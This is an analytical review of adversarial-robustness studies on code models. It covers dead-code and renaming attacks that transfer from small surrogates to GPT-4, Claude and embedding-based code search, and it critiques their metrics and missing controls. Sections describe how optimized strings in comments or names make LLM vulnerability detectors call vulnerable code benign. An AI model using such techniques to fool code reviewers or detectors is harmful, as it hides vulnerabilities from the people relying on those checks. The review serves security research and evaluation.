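Li and Tang define the success rate here as one minus precision, but their figures fit one minus recall. Precision is the share of pairs a model calls equivalent that really are. Recall is the share of truly equivalent pairs that the model recognizes. Every pair in the test is supposed to be equivalent, so any model that calls at least one pair equivalent has 100% precision, and one minus precision is zero.

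For Code Llama with the UniXcoder programs, the headline figure of 64.56% is 100% minus the reported recall of 35.44%. Li and Tang also report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 52.34%. That score is consistent with the recall only if precision is 100%. The 64.56% figure is meaningful if relabelled as the share of equivalent pairs that Code Llama failed to recognize.

#### What caused Code Llama's errors

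The test includes no pairs in which the second function is an unedited copy, a trivially changed copy, or a copy with random insertions, so it doesn't show how often Code Llama would have answered "not equivalent" anyway. A 7-billion-parameter model may have difficulty comparing two long C functions from the FFmpeg and QEMU projects, regardless of which dead code one of them contains.

Several details suggest that the surrogate's guidance contributed little to the transfer rates. The rates on defect detection fit denominators of 158, 239 and 187 pairs, as do HABITAT's direct success rates on UniXcoder, CodeBERT and CodeT5. Li and Tang therefore seem to have included every edited program, whether or not it had fooled the surrogate. With UniXcoder as the surrogate, Code Llama erred on 102 of 158 pairs. Even with 15 insertion points, HABITAT fooled UniXcoder on only 39 of the programs (24.68%).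 If so, at least 63 of Code Llama's 102 errors would involve programs that UniXcoder still classified correctly.

Code Llama also did worse where the edits were lighter. With three insertion points, HABITAT changed 5% to 6% of the tokens in the C functions and 22% to 64% in the authorship files. Code Llama erred on 56% to 65% of the C function pairs but on only 17% to 42% of the authorship pairs. If the insertions were the main cause of the errors, one would expect a higher error rate on the authorship pairs, though the two tasks also differ in language and length.

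Some answers counted as authorship errors may be correct. The statement that prints an empty string changes a Python program's output, and the instruction to ignore dead code, unused names and comments does not cover it, so a model that called such a pair different would be right. In C, printing an empty string with `printf` outputs nothing, so this objection probably does not apply to the defect programs or to the 64.56%.

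Li and Tang add that HABITAT beats the previous best attack by more than 15%. The matching figure in their results is its 15.09-point lead over the CodeTAE rerun on authorship, measured in attacks on the three encoders, not on large language models.

#### StarCoder's low error rate

StarCoder called equivalent pairs different only 3% to 10% of the time. Li and Tang take this as a sign of exceptional robustness and suggest that its architecture may be responsible. StarCoder might be robust, but the test cannot distinguish robustness from a tendency to answer "equivalent". The attack's success rate would be 0% against a model that always answered "equivalent" and 100% against one that always answered "not equivalent". Adding pairs that behave differently, for example with `<` changed to `<=` in a loop condition, would show which models compare the programs and which mostly repeat one answer.

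## From a small summarizer to GPT-4 and Claude

Unlike Li and Tang, Zhang and colleagues gave their surrogate and the large language models the same task, naming a Python function from its body. Their surrogate has 48 million parameters, and their targets include GPT-4 and Claude 2. They posted the experiment as a preprint in 2023. A shorter conference version, *Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reports the same transfer rates and adds an attack written by a language model.

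### Edits guided by a small model

The surrogate is a sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model. Like the comment generators, it has an encoder and a decoder, but it outputs a name instead of a sentence. Zhang and colleagues attacked it with a gradient-based method that Srikant and colleagues published in 2021. The method can add branches that never run, add print statements, rename variables, parameters and object fields, and replace `True` or `False` with an equivalent expression.

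The attack has to decide where to edit and what to write there. Let *P* be the original tokens and *u* the possible new ones. Let *z* hold a 1 for every place the attack edits and a 0 for every place it leaves alone. The edited program is then

(1 − *z*) · *P* + *z* · *u*

The attack searches for the *z* and *u* that move seq2seq's prediction furthest from the correct name, with at most *k* places edited. Zhang and colleagues set *k* to 5. Because a place is either edited or not, the loss changes in jumps, and gradients are of little help in the search. The attack therefore averages the loss over small random shifts to make it change smoothly.

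In the preprint's worked example, the attack added a print statement and several false branches to the constructor of a class that sends notifications. The branches set variables with names like `traverse` and `validity`.

Like the print statements, renaming an object's field inside one method doesn't strictly preserve behaviour, because it breaks any other method that still uses the old name.

### What the large models received

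The dataset has about 14,000 different function names, too many to fit in a prompt for GPT-3.5. So for each program, Zhang and colleagues gave the models a list containing the correct name and 499 others chosen at random. The prompt also included a few unedited functions with their names as examples.

The short list makes the attack harder. An edit that makes seq2seq answer `validate` might lead GPT-4 to the same answer, but a randomly chosen list contains any particular wrong name only about 3.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as a lower bound.

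The format of the code probably helps the attack. Seq2seq reads a program as a single line of lowercase words, without indentation, and the large models received the same text. In this format, the summing function from the start of this report, with a dead branch added, might look like this:

`total = 0 if false : count = 1 for v in values : total = total + v return total`

In Python, only indentation shows where a branch ends. A reader of this line can't be sure whether the loop comes after the false branch or inside it, where it would never run. This makes the edited text more ambiguous than the original, which may explain some of the models' errors. Someone attacking a real tool would submit properly indented code.

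### Transfer rates

Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 functions from 2,800 that seq2seq had named correctly, to limit the cost of querying the large models. Seq2seq names only about 25% of the whole dataset correctly, so the sample contains only functions whose names even a weak model can guess.

Each target then named the 1,000 original functions. The attack's success rate against a target covers only the functions that target named correctly, so the denominator differs between targets. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

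| Model | Originals named correctly | Wrong after the edit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq (surrogate) | 1,000 | about 448 | 44.76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 607 | 179 | 29.49% |
| GPT-4 | 670 | 141 | 21.04% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 474 | 119 | 25.11% |
| Claude 2 | 596 | 137 | 22.99% |
| Code Llama 7B | 90 | 48 | 53.33% |

The 21.04% in the GPT-4 row is 141 errors out of 670. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of these errors fell on the 448 or so programs that had fooled seq2seq. If all 141 did, 31% of those programs also fooled GPT-4. If the errors were spread evenly over the 1,000 programs, the figure would be 14%.

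The surrogate's own rate probably comes from the larger set of 2,800 programs, because it has more than one decimal place and so can't be an exact share of 1,000.

The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is too large to be chance, but the gaps between GPT-4 and the two Claude models could be, because each rate has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. The models are also hard to compare because each rate is a share of the originals that model got right. Claude Instant 1 made fewer new errors than GPT-4 but has a higher rate, because it got fewer originals right.

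Zhang and colleagues distrust the Code Llama figure. Code Llama named only 9% of the originals correctly, mainly because it tended to write long explanations when the prompt called for one word. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the right name anywhere, so some of its 90 correct answers may be accidental, and a small change to the code could easily remove the name from the explanation.

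### Two missing controls

Zhang and colleagues don't report a control with random edits. Inserting five random dead branches and print statements into a flat line of code might cause many of the same errors, so without that control, readers can't tell how much of the 21.04% came from the surrogate's gradients.

Zhang and colleagues also report no repeat run on the unedited programs. The 670 functions were selected because GPT-4 got them right in one run, so its error rate on them before the edit is zero. GPT-4 would probably get a few of them wrong in a second run, even without any edit. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to 0, but note that some randomness remained.

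In one of the preprint's experiments, Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt that let the models answer "I don't know". GPT-4 never used the option, yet its accuracy on the original programs fell from 67% to 64.5%, and the attack's success rate rose from 21.04% to 22.09%. These differences come only from the new wording and any remaining randomness, and they hint at how much the model's answers vary.

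GPT-3.5 behaved very differently. It answered "I don't know" to 83.20% of the edited programs whose originals it had named correctly. When it could give that answer, the attack's success rate on it fell to 6.43%, but it also answered "I don't know" to 27.8% of all the unedited programs.

### Misleading print statements from a language model

The conference version adds an attack that uses no surrogate or gradients. The attacker asks the language model for the opposite of the function's correct name, gives the function the opposite name and inserts a print statement with a blank. The model fills in the blank to suit the false name. The attacker then removes the false name and asks the model what the function should be called.

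| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from seq2seq, up to five edits | 29.49% | 21.04% |
| One model-written print statement | 40.69% | 18.66% |
| Five model-written print statements | 50.91% | 21.94% |

On GPT-3.5, one such print statement did more damage than the edits optimized on seq2seq. On GPT-4, five of them caused about as many errors as the transferred edits (147 against 141). An attacker can therefore match the transfer rate on GPT-4 without a surrogate's weights, just by using words that suggest the wrong name. This is not a random-edit control, because the text is chosen to mislead.

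A more recent attack of this kind also gets high success rates, but it does so by querying its targets. In *AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini rewrites vulnerable C and C++ functions according to 19 rules, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. The rewritten functions fooled six fine-tuned vulnerability detectors 51.18% of the time on average, compared with 16.09% for ALERT. If a detector still catches the function, the attack tries another rewrite, up to a limit, so the result does not measure transfer. Jung and colleagues also tried GPT-4o-mini without the rules. Asking it to evade the detector worked slightly less often (30.21%) than just asking it to rewrite the code (33.94%), so GPT-4o-mini was probably poor at predicting what would fool these detectors.

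### Asking the model to undo the edits

Zhang and colleagues tried four defences that change only the prompt. One adds edited programs with their correct names to the examples. Another is a handwritten instruction to remove false branches and print statements before choosing a name. For the last two, GPT-4 wrote the instruction, either from pairs of original and edited programs or from a description of the attacker's edits.

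The table counts only programs that the model named correctly without a defence. As a baseline, it includes the errors that each defence causes on unedited programs.

| Model and defence | Unedited programs wrong | Edited programs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, none | 0% by selection | 21.04% |
| GPT-4, edited examples | 8.06% | 14.63% |
| GPT-4, handwritten instruction | 8.21% | 16.57% |
| GPT-4, own instruction from program pairs | 4.60% | 4.30% |
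| GPT-4, own instruction from the list of edits | 5.04% | 3.86% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4's instruction from the list of edits | 5.70% | 6.07% |
| Claude Instant 1, edited examples | 9.49% | 9.70% |
| Claude 2, edited examples | 13.42% | 10.91% |

With the best instruction, GPT-4 failed on 3.86% of the edited programs and 5.04% of the unedited ones. The attack therefore no longer had a measurable effect, and the remaining error rate is roughly what a new prompt alone causes. If a repeat run would also cause about 5% to 8% of programs to fail, the edits account for 13 to 16 of the original 21 percentage points.

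The percentages for GPT-4's own instructions fit denominators of 674 programs for GPT-4 and 544 for GPT-3.5, not the original 670 and 607. Zhang and colleagues seem to have rerun the unedited programs and got a different set of correct answers, a tenth smaller for GPT-3.5. The fall from 21.04% to 3.86% is too large for this to explain, but smaller differences between defences may not be meaningful.

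The preprint and the conference version report the same numbers for these defences but describe them differently. The preprint claims that the instruction GPT-4 wrote from program pairs eliminated the attack's effect, although its table lists success rates of 4.3% on GPT-4 and 10.48% on GPT-3.5. It also claims that edited examples helped Code Llama, although the attack's success rate on that model rose from 53.33% to 66.67%. The conference version drops the first claim and correctly describes the defences as ineffective on Code Llama.

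The defence works even though GPT-4 answers with one word and never writes out a cleaned-up program, so the instruction mostly specifies what to ignore. GPT-4 could evidently recognize false branches and stray print statements as irrelevant, but it did not ignore them when the prompt only asked for a name. The transferred edits therefore seem to have distracted the model without stopping it from understanding the code.

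However, undoing the edits requires the defender to know roughly what the attacker does. Also, a model can only guess the original name of a renamed variable, and Zhang and colleagues found that adding a request for standard variable names made their handwritten instruction less effective. The instruction that nearly eliminated the transferred attack did not help on programs with five model-written print statements. GPT-4 failed on 22.24% of them with the instruction and 21.94% without it, although the instruction explicitly tells the model to remove added print statements. This is probably because a message written to fit a plausible function is harder to recognize as an addition than a variable called `traverse`.

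### Optimized strings on GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini

All five of Zhang and colleagues' targets date from 2023. The closest test on later models is in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026), where the targets decide whether a C or C++ function contains a vulnerability. Sun and colleagues used the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B as a surrogate and optimized strings on ten vulnerable functions to make it answer "benign". They then inserted the strings, unchanged, into 5,000 other functions and submitted these to six models. A string could go into a variable name, a comment, a dead branch or one of two kinds of preprocessor text that the compiler ignores.

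The rates below cover only functions that the target first flagged as vulnerable.

| Target | Flagged before | Renaming | Best single place | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.00% | 31.09% | 71.61% | 87.00% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.62% | 10.62% | 28.14% | 44.04% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.42% | 26.94% | 98.84% | 99.38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.04% | 34.66% | 99.03% | 99.68% |
| CodeAstra | 69.08% | 4.72% | 78.60% | 95.00% |
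| StarCoder2-15B | 99.04% | 1.31% | 86.83% | 87.72% |

The last column counts a success if any of five versions of the function fools the target, so it gives the success rate for an attacker with five tries. An attacker with one try has at most the success rate in the second-to-last column. Zhang and colleagues' 21.04% is also a one-try rate.

In random-edit controls by Sun and colleagues, random tokens placed in a comment succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for an optimized string of the same length. The 91.5% figure matches the result for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model from the surrogate's family, and there is no comparable control for GPT-4o. Still, the 78-point gap is strong evidence that a surrogate's guidance can transfer to another language model.

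Renaming looks much weaker. Random new names fooled the models 7% to 30% of the time, and names optimized on a surrogate model fooled them 1.31% to 34.66% of the time. On CodeAstra and StarCoder2, the rate for optimized names was below the lowest rate for random names. A larger surrogate hardly helped against GPT-5-mini. Names optimized on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fooled it 13.4% of the time, compared with 10.62% for names from the smaller one.

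Attacks placed in comments may succeed partly for reasons that have little to do with understanding code. An unoptimized comment containing the answer "benign" in the expected output format fooled the models 55% to 99% of the time. Stripping comments and preprocessor text before the model reads the code completely stops three of the five insertions, but it also changes some answers on unedited code.

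Sun and colleagues tested 500 harmless functions to check that the strings do not just push every answer toward "benign". All those the models had called benign stayed benign, but strings that did push every answer that way would give the same result. A better test would use harmless functions that the models had wrongly flagged, and there were plenty of these, since GPT-5-mini flagged 54% of harmless functions. If the strings change those answers to "benign" as well, they are shifting the models' answers in general and not hiding a particular vulnerability.

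*Acoda* (Rao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also reports that edited programs transfer between language models, but it counts a refusal to analyse the code as a success. Wang and colleagues tested transfer to closed models in code search, which the next section covers.

### Random edits on newer models

Several newer studies test many models on the same kinds of edited programs without optimizing the programs on any surrogate model. Their results show how high an error rate random edits can cause.

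In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked 14 models to predict what short Python functions return. They rewrote each function in two ways, once by changing its structure (for example, swapping branches or adding dead code) and once by replacing its names with random ones from real projects.

| Model | Original | Restructured | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
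| GPT-5.2 | 99.24% | 76.40% | 75.75% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20% | 87.92% | 93.88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24% | 95.79% | 98.37% |

GPT-5.2 failed on at least 23% of the functions it had got right before they were restructured. This is close to GPT-4's error rate on edits optimized against a seq2seq model, although the tasks differ. A transfer rate of around 20% is therefore possible without a surrogate model.

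However, the edits may not have caused GPT-5.2's drop in accuracy. Its accuracy also fell from about 99% to 76.17% when Spiess and colleagues kept the original functions and only added instructions to track types and exceptions. The 99% score may therefore be unusually high, perhaps because GPT-5.2 had memorized the benchmark's answers in their usual format.

In *TREAT* (2025), a set of reliability tests for code models, reasoning models lost less performance than other models. Average performance fell by 1.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, but by more than 20% for GPT-4o. Misleading comments caused the largest drops.

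*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) includes the repeat-run control that the GPT-4 experiment lacked. Ravi Mangal and Corina Păsăreanu worked on both studies. The 2026 study tested agents, models that work through a task in many steps, on 54 real bug reports from software projects. Each agent tried each bug 20 times in the original code and once in each of 20 randomly edited versions.

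The agents used Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 or Qwen 3.6-27B. The share of bugs fixed fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, a statistically significant drop in only 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. When the edited code contained too many decoys, the agents often noticed and restored the original files from version control, so Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of decoys.

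### Edits that are harder to undo

An agent can't easily undo an edit that looks like ordinary development work. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) collected 21 common kinds of change from real projects, such as moving repeated code into a shared function. They applied these to C and C++ projects with known vulnerabilities and asked agents to find an input that triggers the vulnerability. A model made the changes without knowing where the vulnerability was, and nobody optimized the changes against the agents.

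Six combinations of model and agent software, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 32.8% of attempts on the original projects and 20.4% on the changed ones. Most of the individual rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which would fit ten projects with three attempts each, so a single rate is imprecise. However, when Zhu and colleagues repeated some tests up to nine times, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the original projects stayed between 62% and 65%, and its rate on the changed projects stayed about 33 percentage points lower.

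They then let GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the changed code before looking for the vulnerability, much as Zhang and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to undo the edits. Rewriting recovered only 3.5 points on average, even when the agent knew which change had been made. On standard edits such as renaming and adding dead code, it recovered 25.9 points.

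## Code search, from CodeT5+ to closed embedding models and Gemini

An attack on code search tries to make an irrelevant program appear among the results for a query, whereas the attacks in the earlier experiments made a model give a wrong answer about the adversarial program itself. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues attacked code search by changing only identifiers, such as variable and function names. They chose the new names using CodeT5+, an open model with 110 million parameters. The renamed programs also rose in the rankings of a model with 7 billion parameters and of Voyage-code-3, a closed commercial model. Much of the effect came from names that resemble words in the query, and CodeT5+'s gradient added a smaller part.

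### Searching with vectors

Running a large language model on millions of functions for every query would cost too much. Instead, an embedding model turns each function into a vector in advance, and the search engine stores the vectors. When a developer types a query, the model turns that into a vector too, and the engine returns the functions whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

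Sim(*Q*, *C*) = *E(Q)* · *E(C)* / (‖*E(Q)*‖ ‖*E(C)*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Wang and colleagues multiply it by 100, and the gains below use that scale.

Embedding models usually learn from pairs of descriptions and functions. As Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025) explain in *OASIS*, training pulls the vectors of a matching pair together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Programmers often describe a function called `load_data` with the words "load" and "data", so shared words help identify a match, but they can also mislead. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, two wrong functions share more words with the query than the right one. To reduce this problem, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, also called OASIS, to rank similar but incorrect functions from the same code repository by how close they are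 to the description.

In Wang and colleagues' attack, the attacker chooses a query and a program irrelevant to it, renames the program's identifiers, and gets the program into the search index, for example by publishing it in a public repository.

### How the attack chooses names

Suppose the attacker wants to replace a token *s* in an identifier with another token *t*. Each candidate gets the score

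(*e(t)* − *e(s)*) · Σ ∇Sim + α · max *e(q)* · *e(t)*

The first part is the usual gradient estimate, with similarity to the query in place of the loss. The second part is a bonus for tokens that resemble a word in the query. It compares *t* with each query token *q* and uses the closest match. Wang and colleagues set its weight, α, to 0.1.

Two tokens in a program may have the same best replacement. To keep different identifiers distinct, the attack uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for one-to-one matching, to find the assignment with the highest total score.

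To keep names plausible and in their original style, the attack requires each new name to have at least as many underscores or capital letters as the old one. Without this constraint, it turned `hdu_data` into `getToElasticsearchgpu`.

The attack runs for five rounds, then keeps the version with the highest similarity on the surrogate. The original program is one of the candidates, so the attack can't lower the similarity on the surrogate.

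One example is a C++ function that reverses an array of bytes. The query describes a function that copies the content of one string reference to another, provided as the output, by direct assignment. The attack renamed `s` to `reference`, `len` to `content`, `t` to `output` and `ix` to `assignment`, all words from the query. The function still reverses bytes, but its similarity to the query rose from 38.5 to 65.4 on CodeT5+ and from 10.4 to 50.7 on Nomic-embed-code.

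Wang and colleagues check the renamed programs with a parser but do not report running them. In another example, the method `write_fits` became `load_fast`, which would break any code that still called `write_fits`.

### Gains on models the search never used

The main test uses 10,000 pairs from CoSQA, each made up of a query and a Python function. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) built this dataset of 20,604 labelled pairs using queries from Bing's search logs, according to *Survey of Code Search Based on Deep Learning* (2023). The targets include OASIS, Voyage-code-3 and Nomic-embed-code. Nomic-embed-code is an open 7-billion-parameter model that Nomic (2025) trained on descriptions and code from public repositories.

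The table gives the average gain in similarity and, for transfer, the correlation between the gains on the surrogate and the target.

| Model tested | Gain, names chosen on CodeT5+ | Correlation | Gain, names chosen on OASIS | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 38.86 (direct) | | 23.23 | 0.76 |
| OASIS | 18.15 | 0.63 | 13.68 (direct) | |
| Nomic-embed-code | 39.25 | 0.62 | 28.37 | 0.85 |
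| Voyage-code-3 | 27.13 | 0.64 | 19.04 | 0.88 |

With CodeT5+ as the surrogate, similarity rose for about 99% of the pairs on every model. The search found no improvement on CodeT5+ for 101 pairs, so it left those programs unchanged. Of the other 9,899 pairs, similarity failed to rise for only one on OASIS, four on Nomic-embed-code and three on Voyage-code-3.

A correlation of 0.6 means that the gain on CodeT5+ accounts for about 40% of the variation in the gain on the target. An attacker can use the gain on CodeT5+ to pick the most promising programs before submitting any to the target. The correlation is weaker evidence that the models share a weakness, because some programs are easier to attack on any model. For example, a function with ten variables has more places for misleading words than a function with one.

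Names chosen on CodeT5+ raised OASIS's similarity by 18.15 points, while names chosen on OASIS itself raised it by only 13.68, so a direct attack is not an upper limit on transfer here. Wang and colleagues attribute OASIS's small gains to its crowded similarity scores and its training on near misses, but neither would explain why names chosen on a surrogate work better than names chosen on OASIS. The search probably works worse on OASIS. Its tokenizer often attaches a space or an operator to the start of a name, and the replacement has to keep it, which complicates the search.

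The results also hold on other datasets. On 1,000 pairs from CodeSearchNet, similarity rose for every program on all four models. On a set of programming exercises in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, names chosen using CodeT5+ raised similarity on Nomic-embed-code by 26 to 31 points, depending on the language.

An attacker also does not need the exact query. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini reword the queries and measured the gains again on the same attacked programs. On CoSQA, the gain on Voyage-code-3 fell only from 27.13 to 25.23. They conclude that the attack targets the intent behind a query, not its wording. The C++ results fit this less well, since the gain on CodeT5+ fell from 26.60 to 10.58. Part of what the search found on the surrogate apparently depended on the original wording.

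### Why a similarity gain is not a success rate

The 99% figure means that renaming nearly always made a program more similar to the query. It counts any increase in similarity, even one too small to change the ranking, whereas a transfer rate counts only the programs that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

The same gain in similarity also matters more on some models than on others. Voyage-code-3 gives irrelevant CoSQA functions an average similarity of 37.83 and right answers an average of 71.43, so an irrelevant program has to gain 33.60 points to look like a typical right answer. The last column below shows the average gain as a fraction of this gap for each model, with CodeT5+ as the surrogate. The C++ pairs come from the benchmark in *CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

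| Data and model | Irrelevant code | Right answer | Average gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSQA, CodeT5+ | 20.60 | 54.15 | 38.86 | 116% |
| CoSQA, OASIS | 47.13 | 68.53 | 18.15 | 85% |
| CoSQA, Nomic-embed-code | 1.95 | 41.77 | 39.25 | 99% |
| CoSQA, Voyage-code-3 | 37.83 | 71.43 | 27.13 | 81% |
| CLARC, CodeT5+ | 25.80 | 52.91 | 26.60 | 98% |
| CLARC, OASIS | 54.61 | 85.80 | 13.10 | 42% |
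| CLARC, Nomic-embed-code | 7.44 | 55.71 | 24.66 | 51% |
| CLARC, Voyage-code-3 | 40.08 | 73.93 | 13.96 | 41% |

Nomic-embed-code and OASIS are about equally vulnerable on CoSQA when the gain in similarity is measured against the gap to a right answer, although the gain itself is more than twice as large for Nomic-embed-code. On CLARC, the average renamed program closes less than half of that gap on OASIS and Voyage-code-3, even though similarity rose for more than 98% of pairs.

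Studies of attacks on text search usually report how often an adversarial document reaches the top 20 results, as *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) does. Wang and colleagues also define the attacker's goal as a place among the top results, but they instead report how far the right answer falls in the ranking.

### Effects on search results

Their measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A query scores 1 if the right function comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth, and MRR is the average over all queries, multiplied by 100.

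For each query, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the irrelevant functions with versions renamed for that query. The CoSQA pool has 500 functions, so about 50 renamed programs were ranked against one right answer. Voyage-code-3's MRR fell from 87.06 to 9.52. Wang and colleagues describe the largest drops as "up to 77%", but this drop is 77.54 points, or 89% of the original score.

Renamed programs close only 81% of the gap to the right answer on average, but one can still outscore it because the attacker has 50 attempts. The gains on Voyage-code-3 have a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the renamed programs' similarities vary by about as much, the best of 50 would score about 20 points above their average of 65, well above a typical right answer at 71.

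The table adds the results for CLARC. The table's last column comes from the earlier benchmark paper, in which Wang and colleagues gave random names to every function in the pool, including the correct answers, without targeting any particular query.

| Model | CoSQA, before | CoSQA, attacked | CLARC, before | CLARC, attacked | CLARC, all names random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 74.08 | 1.79 | 58.84 | 2.16 | 29.52 |
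| OASIS | 80.57 | 5.99 | 86.54 | 65.95 | 78.74 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 83.03 | 5.95 | 86.23 | 55.96 | 72.78 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 87.06 | 9.52 | 86.92 | 61.26 | 80.68 |

The CLARC columns all use the same 526 queries and C++ functions. Voyage-code-3 lost about 6 points when no function had a meaningful name, and about 26 when a tenth of the wrong functions had names chosen to bring them closer to the query. It can find most of these functions without useful names, but misleading names strongly affect its results. The last column is not a random-edit control for the attack, because the two experiments change different programs. A control would give random names to the same tenth of wrong functions and leave the rest unchanged. Random names seem unlikely to bring those functions closer to a query.

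Results on CoSQA may overstate the damage. According to MongoDB's *voyage-code-3* (2024), 51% of the queries in the original dataset were paired with code that did not match them, and attacks can more easily lower the rank of a weakly matching answer. The problem is probably smaller in the version Wang and colleagues used, because Voyage-code-3 ranked the listed answer first for 79.4% of the queries there.

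The attack needs far fewer than 50 programs to take first place. With five renamed programs per query, the share of queries for which Voyage-code-3 ranked the right answer first fell by 58.8 percentage points, but the share with the right answer in the top ten fell by only 1.2 points. The small drop in the top ten is expected because five programs can push an answer from first place to no lower than sixth. With 50, the right answer dropped out of the top 20 for more than half of the queries.

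#### One corpus for every query

These experiments rebuild the pool for every query, which a real attacker cannot do. In a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues used 20 CoSQA queries and one fixed corpus of 500 functions, including the 20 right answers. For each query, they renamed 50 irrelevant functions and inserted only the one that CodeT5+ scored as most similar to the query. They then optimized each program for two or four queries at once, which reduced the number of inserted programs to ten or five.

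| Model | MRR lost, 20 programs | MRR lost, 10 programs | MRR lost, 5 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 38.2 | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| OASIS | 11.9 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 14.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 |

Without an attack, all three models had an MRR of about 80. Under attack, nomic-embed-code lost 14.4 points, compared with 77 in the test with separate pools. For all three models, the right answer stayed in the top five for at least 90% of the queries.

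These figures allow a rough estimate of the transfer rate. With 20 queries, moving one right answer from first place to second lowers MRR by 2.5 points. If every drop in MRR came from such a move, the attack succeeded for about 15 queries on CodeT5+, six on Nomic-embed-code and five on OASIS. Most programs that outranked the right answer on the surrogate would then have failed to do so on the other two models, even though nearly all of them probably gained some similarity there. Twenty queries are too few for a precise rate, and Wang and colleagues did not run this test on Voyage-code-3.

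They also did not test its successor, voyage-code-4, whose release OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, dates to August 13, 2026.

### Asking a language model to find the function

A large language model can also search code by reading all the candidates at once. Wang and colleagues tested this with RepoQA, a benchmark by Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024). The model receives a long stretch of code from a real project and a detailed description of one function, and must find that function. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the descriptions and was told not to reveal the names of the function or its variables.

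For each query, Wang and colleagues replaced two irrelevant functions with versions renamed to attack CodeT5+. The replacements made up less than 10% of the text that the language model read. The table gives the percentage of functions found.

| Language | GPT-5.4-mini, before | After | Gemini-3.1-Pro, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 96 | 81 | 95 | 79 |
| C++ | 92 | 70 | 92 | 72 |
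| Java | 94 | 73 | 95 | 77 |
| Rust | 92 | 78 | 95 | 80 |
| TypeScript | 99 | 83 | 98 | 82 |

GPT-5.4-mini failed on at least 15 of every 96 Python functions it had previously found, or about 16%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro failed on about 17%. These figures are closer to transfer rates than the similarity gains are. They are high for a change that renames two functions in a long prompt, and the two models lost similar amounts in every language.

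RepoQA probably makes the attack easier, because its descriptions deliberately omit the correct function's own names, while the attack fills the wrong functions with words from the description. A developer's real query would more often share words with the correct function too.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not how often the models chose one of the two renamed functions. They also give no results for a repeat run or for two randomly renamed functions, so some of the new errors may have other causes. They describe 200 RepoQA queries in three languages but report results for five languages, so it is unclear how many tasks each percentage is based on.

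### How much the surrogate contributes

Wang and colleagues removed the gradient, the style constraint and the query-word bonus in turn to see what each does in the attack. The table gives the average similarity gains on 10,000 CoSQA pairs and the language models' drop in RepoQA accuracy, in percentage points, averaged here over the five languages.

| Version of the attack | Gain on CodeT5+ | Gain on Nomic-embed-code | Accuracy lost, GPT-5.4-mini | Accuracy lost, Gemini-3.1-Pro |
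|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.86 | 39.25 | 17.6 | 17.0 |
| No gradient | 30.91 | 35.35 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| No style constraint | 39.48 | 39.95 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| No query-word bonus | 30.93 | 22.68 | 6.2 | 8.4 |

Without the gradient, the attack mostly replaces names with words from the query, or with the closest words that fit the style constraint. This still achieves 90% of the full gain on Nomic-embed-code. Removing the query-word bonus instead lowers the gain on that model by 42%, from 39.25 to 22.68.

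Names chosen for their closeness to the query also transferred better than names chosen by gradient. The query-based names gained 30.91 points on CodeT5+, the surrogate, and 35.35 on Nomic-embed-code, the target. The gradient-based names gained 30.93 on CodeT5+ but only 22.68 on Nomic-embed-code, so about a quarter of their effect was specific to CodeT5+.

The gradient's 22.68 points are still a substantial transfer, but some of them may also come from query words. In 83% of cases, the token that the full attack chose was among the 20 that the gradient alone ranked highest. The gradient and the bonus often favour the same words, which would explain why adding the gradient to the bonus gains only 3.9 more points on Nomic-embed-code.

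Attacks on text search have shown something similar. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025) reports that its adversarial passages transferred very well to search engines that only match keywords, because the passages usually contained important words from the query. Their success there cannot depend on a weakness specific to neural networks.

The version without the gradient still uses the surrogate, CodeT5+. It uses CodeT5+'s token vectors to judge which words are close to the query, and its similarity scores to choose the best version of each program. A cleaner baseline would copy words from the query into the names without using any model. If that baseline gained around 35 points on Nomic-embed-code, the surrogate would have contributed only about 4 of the 39. A much smaller gain would mean that the surrogate's token vectors and scores matter more than the ablation suggests.

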